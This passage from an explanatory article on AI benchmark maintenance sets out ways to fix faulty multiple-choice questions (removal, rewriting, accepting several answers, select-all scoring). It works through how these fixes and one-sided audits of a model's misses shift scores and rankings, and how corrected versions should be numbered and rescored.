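Removing faulty questions can skew a benchmark's mix of topics, because faults tend to cluster in certain topics. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about laboratory troubleshooting, and the maintainer removes 25 of those and 15 of the others. Troubleshooting then falls from 10% of the benchmark to 7.8%. If a model gets 60% of troubleshooting questions and 90% of the rest right, its overall score would rise from 87.0% to 87.7%, even though its accuracy on each topic hasn't changed. The maintainer can prevent this by calculating accuracy separately for each topic and weighting the results by each topic's original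 share of the questions.

Weighting the remaining questions can't make up for a topic that has lost all of its questions. HellaSwag asks models to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. *BenchMarker* reports that every HellaSwag question sampled broke at least two of its 19 writing rules, so a filter that removes questions with two or more violations would remove the whole sample.

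### Rewriting the question

A small change can often repair a question, but it can also change what the question tests. If Mercury replaces Neptune in the planet question, the question still tests whether a model knows that Saturn has rings. Asking which planet has the most extensive rings keeps Neptune as a distractor, but requires the model to compare the planets' rings. Both versions have one good answer, but they may not be equally difficult.

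Moore and Diana review a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Expert reviewers found no flaws in 17 of the revised questions, but only 14 still tested the intended content. Checking only for flaws would have missed some of the questions that no longer tested that content.

A rewrite can also introduce another valid answer. In a question about which planet has rings, replacing the distractor Neptune with Jupiter would repeat the problem, because Jupiter has faint rings too. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but a model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing.

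*BenchMarker*'s judges flagged 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having distractors that were also correct. Gema and colleagues estimated that only 1.54% of MMLU questions have multiple correct answers, so the judges probably raised many false alarms or used a looser definition. The increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more informative than either figure, and it fits the MMLU-Pro team's finding that model-written distractors were the main source of false negatives (correct options marked as wrong).

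To test whether models can repair questions, the *BenchMarker* team used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. Each of three models received questions with a list of the flaws that the tool had detected, and had to return corrected versions. The tool then checked the results:

| Model that rewrote the questions | Two or more flaws before | Two or more flaws after | No flaws after | At least one new flaw |
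|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The rewriting helped, but about two thirds of the rewritten questions still had at least two flaws, and more than half had a new one. A flaw could be a violation of any of the 19 rules, so the table doesn't show how many rewrites had a second valid answer. *KLEAR* has better evidence on that problem. Its revisions introduced it more often than they fixed it.

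The same automated tool judged the questions before and after the rewrite, and Moore and Diana point out that its verdicts don't show what experts would have found. Some of the new flaws may be false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged a sound question 5% of the time on each of 19 rules, independently, it would report at least one flaw in 62% of sound questions (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The experiment also used a single simple prompt, so a process that checked each draft and tried again might do better.

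Every rewritten question needs a fresh audit of all its options, including the unchanged ones, because a new stem can make an old distractor true. The auditor should be a different model from the one that wrote the revision, and shouldn't be told that the question is a revision. In another study from Moore and Diana's review, ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference between 36 original health questions and their revised versions, but four of the study's authors preferred the revisions. The authors had practised applying the criteria together, which may explain part of the difference. Knowing which questions were revised is another possible cause, and hiding that information from the auditor removes it.

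After the audit, a subject expert should confirm that the rewritten question tests the same knowledge as the original. If a second rewrite also fails, removing the question is probably better than trying again, since each attempt gives the auditor another chance to miss a fault.

### Accepting several answers

If the maintainer accepts both Saturn and Neptune as answers to the planet question, a model earns the point for either. The question doesn't change, so the maintainer can rescore every model without running the models again. But rescoring requires a record of which option each model chose, and a response matrix of ones and zeros doesn't include that.

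Accepting two answers makes guessing easier. A random guess on the planet question succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. If 60 questions in a four-option benchmark of 1,000 have two accepted answers, the expected score from guessing rises from 25% to 26.5%. The overall change is small, but those 60 questions become less useful for separating models that know the answer from models that don't.

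The adjudicator also has to decide which options deserve credit, which is harder than deciding whether the question is faulty. In the question about what a whale is, "an animal" is true, but accepting it would reward a less informative answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that medical benchmarks allow more than one defensible answer. They suggest that clinicians write answer keys that list acceptable alternatives for open-ended tests, where models see no options. This would also work for multiple-choice tests, where clinicians could note the alternatives while writing each question instead of waiting for an audit.

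### Asking for all the valid answers

A *select-all question*, the format that the Virology Capabilities Test uses, requires the model to mark every correct option, which makes scoring more complicated. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, used several measures to score models on 1,604 such questions from fields including law, news and biomedicine:

- *Exact match* gives a point only if the model marks all the correct options and no others.
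- The *Jaccard index* is the number of correctly marked options divided by the number of options that are either marked or correct.
- *Precision* is the share of marked options that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of correct options that the model marks.

For the planet question, where Saturn and Neptune are correct, these measures give:

| Options the model marks | Exact match | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall |
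|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Saturn and Neptune | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saturn, Neptune and Mars | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model can score well on precision by marking only its surest answer, and on recall by marking every option. The Jaccard index penalises both but gives them the same score here, so it helps to report it with exact match and the average difference between the number of options marked and the number that are correct.

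Xu and colleagues found large gaps between these measures. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact match, 41.8%, although its precision was 87.5% and its recall 81.2%. Most models marked too few options. Llama 3.1 70B marked about one too few on average, which gave it one of the highest precision scores (89.6%) but an exact match of only 17.9%.

A test on three models suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing how many answers to mark. Their average exact match was 33.0% with the normal prompt and 54.0% when the prompt gave the number of correct answers for each question. When the prompt told the models to examine each option separately, exact match fell to 30.5% and they marked even fewer options.

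These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. They also don't predict scores on a converted MMLU, where most questions would still have only one correct answer. Every question in *SATA-BENCH* has at least two, which the prompt states. If the maintainer converted only the faulty questions, the new instruction would reveal which questions have several answers. Converting every question would avoid this, but the new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones.

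Many questions can't be converted to "select all that apply" because that format requires every option to be clearly true or false. In the laboratory balance question, A and B are both reasonable things to check first, but asking for all that apply would change the task from setting priorities to listing possible causes.

Xu and colleagues also split each question into single-answer questions, each with one correct option and all the incorrect ones. The planet question would become two, one offering Saturn, Mars and Venus, and the other offering Neptune, Mars and Venus. The three models answered every part correctly for 45.5% of the original questions, compared with an exact match of 33.0% on the select-all versions. Splitting keeps the single-answer format, but each part has fewer options, so guessing is easier. If a question is split in two, each part should count for half a point so that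 its topic doesn't gain weight in the overall score.

### Effects on scores and rankings

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical audit, removing the 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three percentage points and changed their ranking only by breaking one tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had both scored 86.83%, but after the removal Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. These percentages imply that Pro had matched the answer key on 28 of the flagged questions and Flash on 19, so the tie depended on Pro's nine extra matches with doubtful keys. The 0.3-point gap is too small to show that Flash is the better model.

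The stable order is only partly reassuring, because all twelve models missed the same 65 of the 125 questions. Removing a question that every model missed can't change their order, so only the other 60 could have changed it. Removing the 65 alone would have raised both DeepSeek models to 88.7%, an increase equal to about two thirds of their total gain. Only 37 of the 125 questions were flagged for an equally defensible alternative, so questions with more than one valid answer can't alone explain the rise in scores or the stable order.

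Revisions sometimes change rankings dramatically. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the benchmark was revised. This example shows that faulty scoring can badly distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure the effect of multiple valid answers, because GSM8K requires models to write out a number and so has no distractors that could be valid. Grading errors were by far the most common fault in the first 100 questions the team checked, and a model that habitually writes "$7.00" could lose many more points to such errors than one that writes "$7". Strong models' scores on GSM8K are also close together, so a small correction can move a model many places.

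The *BenchMarker* team made a more careful comparison. They ranked ten models on twelve benchmarks, then ranked them again using only questions with fewer than two writing flaws. Removing questions can shuffle a ranking by chance, so they also kept random sets of the same size and averaged the results over 100 draws:

| Model | All questions | Filtered questions | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
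| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |

Filtering out flagged questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking, which was more than random removal would explain, according to the team's statistical test. Removing questions that appear online, or questions that models could answer through shortcuts, didn't change the ranking.

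The random sets also help explain the higher scores. GPT-5 should score about 87.8% on questions drawn at random from the whole collection, but it scored 91.6% on the random sets. The team presumably drew these sets to match the number of questions that survived in each benchmark, which would give more weight to exam-based benchmarks with fewer flaws. If so, nearly half of GPT-5's eight-point rise comes from the changed mix of benchmarks rather than from better questions.

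Moore and Diana add that filtered questions may differ from the rest in content and difficulty, even within one benchmark, so this comparison doesn't show that correcting the flaws would change the ranking. At least one of the filtering judges was also a Gemini model. If it tended to pass questions that Gemini models find easy, that could have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro reach first place. A stronger test would repair the questions without changing their topics and run every model on both versions.

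### Why auditing only a model's misses inflates its score

Developers often look for faulty questions among the ones their model got wrong. This saves time, since those are the questions where a fault appears to have lowered the model's score. But a model also gains points from faulty questions when its answer happens to match the key, and checking only the questions it missed leaves those points in place.

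Take a benchmark with 940 sound questions and 60 that have two equally good answers. A model gets 846 of the sound questions right (90%). On the other 60 it always picks one of the two good answers, and it matches the key 30 times. Its score depends on what the developer does with the 60:

| Treatment of the 60 questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | (846 + 30) / 1,000 | 87.6% |
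| Remove only the 30 that the model missed | (846 + 30) / 970 | 90.3% |
| Remove all 60 | 846 / 940 | 90.0% |
| Accept both answers | (846 + 60) / 1,000 | 90.6% |

Removing only the misses gives a score 0.3 points higher than removing all 60 questions, because the 30 lucky matches still count. Accepting both answers gives an even higher score, but this increase is legitimate because the model picks a valid answer to all 60 questions.

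The bias is much larger when the developer compares its model with another. Suppose a rival model of equal ability also matches the key on 30 of the 60 questions, and its choices are independent of the developer's model's. It then matches the key on about 15 of the 30 questions that the developer removed. Its score becomes (876 − 15)/970, or 88.8%, so it appears to be 1.5 points worse than the developer's model even though the two are equally good.

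False flags add to the problem. The model also missed 94 sound questions. If the auditor wrongly flags nine of them and the developer removes those too, the score rises to 876/961, or 91.2%. Removing a wrongly flagged question that the model got right would lower its score, but an audit of misses doesn't cover those questions.

The simplest solution is to audit every question without knowing which models got it right. If that costs too much, the developer can audit all the misses and a random sample of the correct answers. Suppose a sample of 200 of the 876 correct answers includes seven questions with two valid answers. That suggests about 31 such questions among all 876, for a corrected score of (876 − 31)/(1,000 − 61), or 90.0%. The estimate is rough, but sampling error should move the score by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

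The medical audit was less one-sided because it pooled the results of twelve models. But removing the 65 questions that every model had missed was certain to raise all the scores, whether or not the flags were right.

### Versions, reasons and rescoring

A corrected benchmark needs a new version number, because two papers that both report "accuracy on MMLU" may otherwise be using different questions. Removing questions or accepting more answers could take a benchmark from version 1.0 to 1.1, since the maintainer can recalculate old scores from saved answers. Rewriting questions or making them select-all would require version 2.0, because every model has to be tested again.

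Each question should keep a permanent identifier, and a rewritten question should get a new one that links to the original. Moore and Diana recommend stable identifiers partly so that researchers don't mistake results on reused questions for independent evidence. Identifiers also help with duplicate questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of questions with identical stems in MedBullets, and four of those pairs also had identical options. A maintainer who corrects one question in a pair should check the other.

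The maintainer should also publish a list of changes that gives the type of fault, the action taken and the reason, with a source where possible. Outsiders can then challenge a decision, and a later maintainer won't undo it by accident. For a dangerous-capability benchmark, the public list may have to give only a fault code, with the reasons shared privately with approved reviewers. Rejected flags and failed rewrites are worth recording too, since another auditor will probably flag the same questions.

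All of this takes continuing work, and Truong and colleagues call for ongoing maintenance in place of a "publish-and-forget" culture. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the team, described developers' reactions as mixed in *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): most accept that benchmarks need to be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

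Finally, the maintainer should rescore every model on the leaderboard, not only new ones or those whose developers complained. Otherwise, a model scored on version 1.1 could overtake one scored on 1.0 just because its test had fewer faulty questions. If an older model is no longer available to answer the rewritten questions, the maintainer can still compare it with newer models on the unchanged questions, and should list that result separately from the full score.
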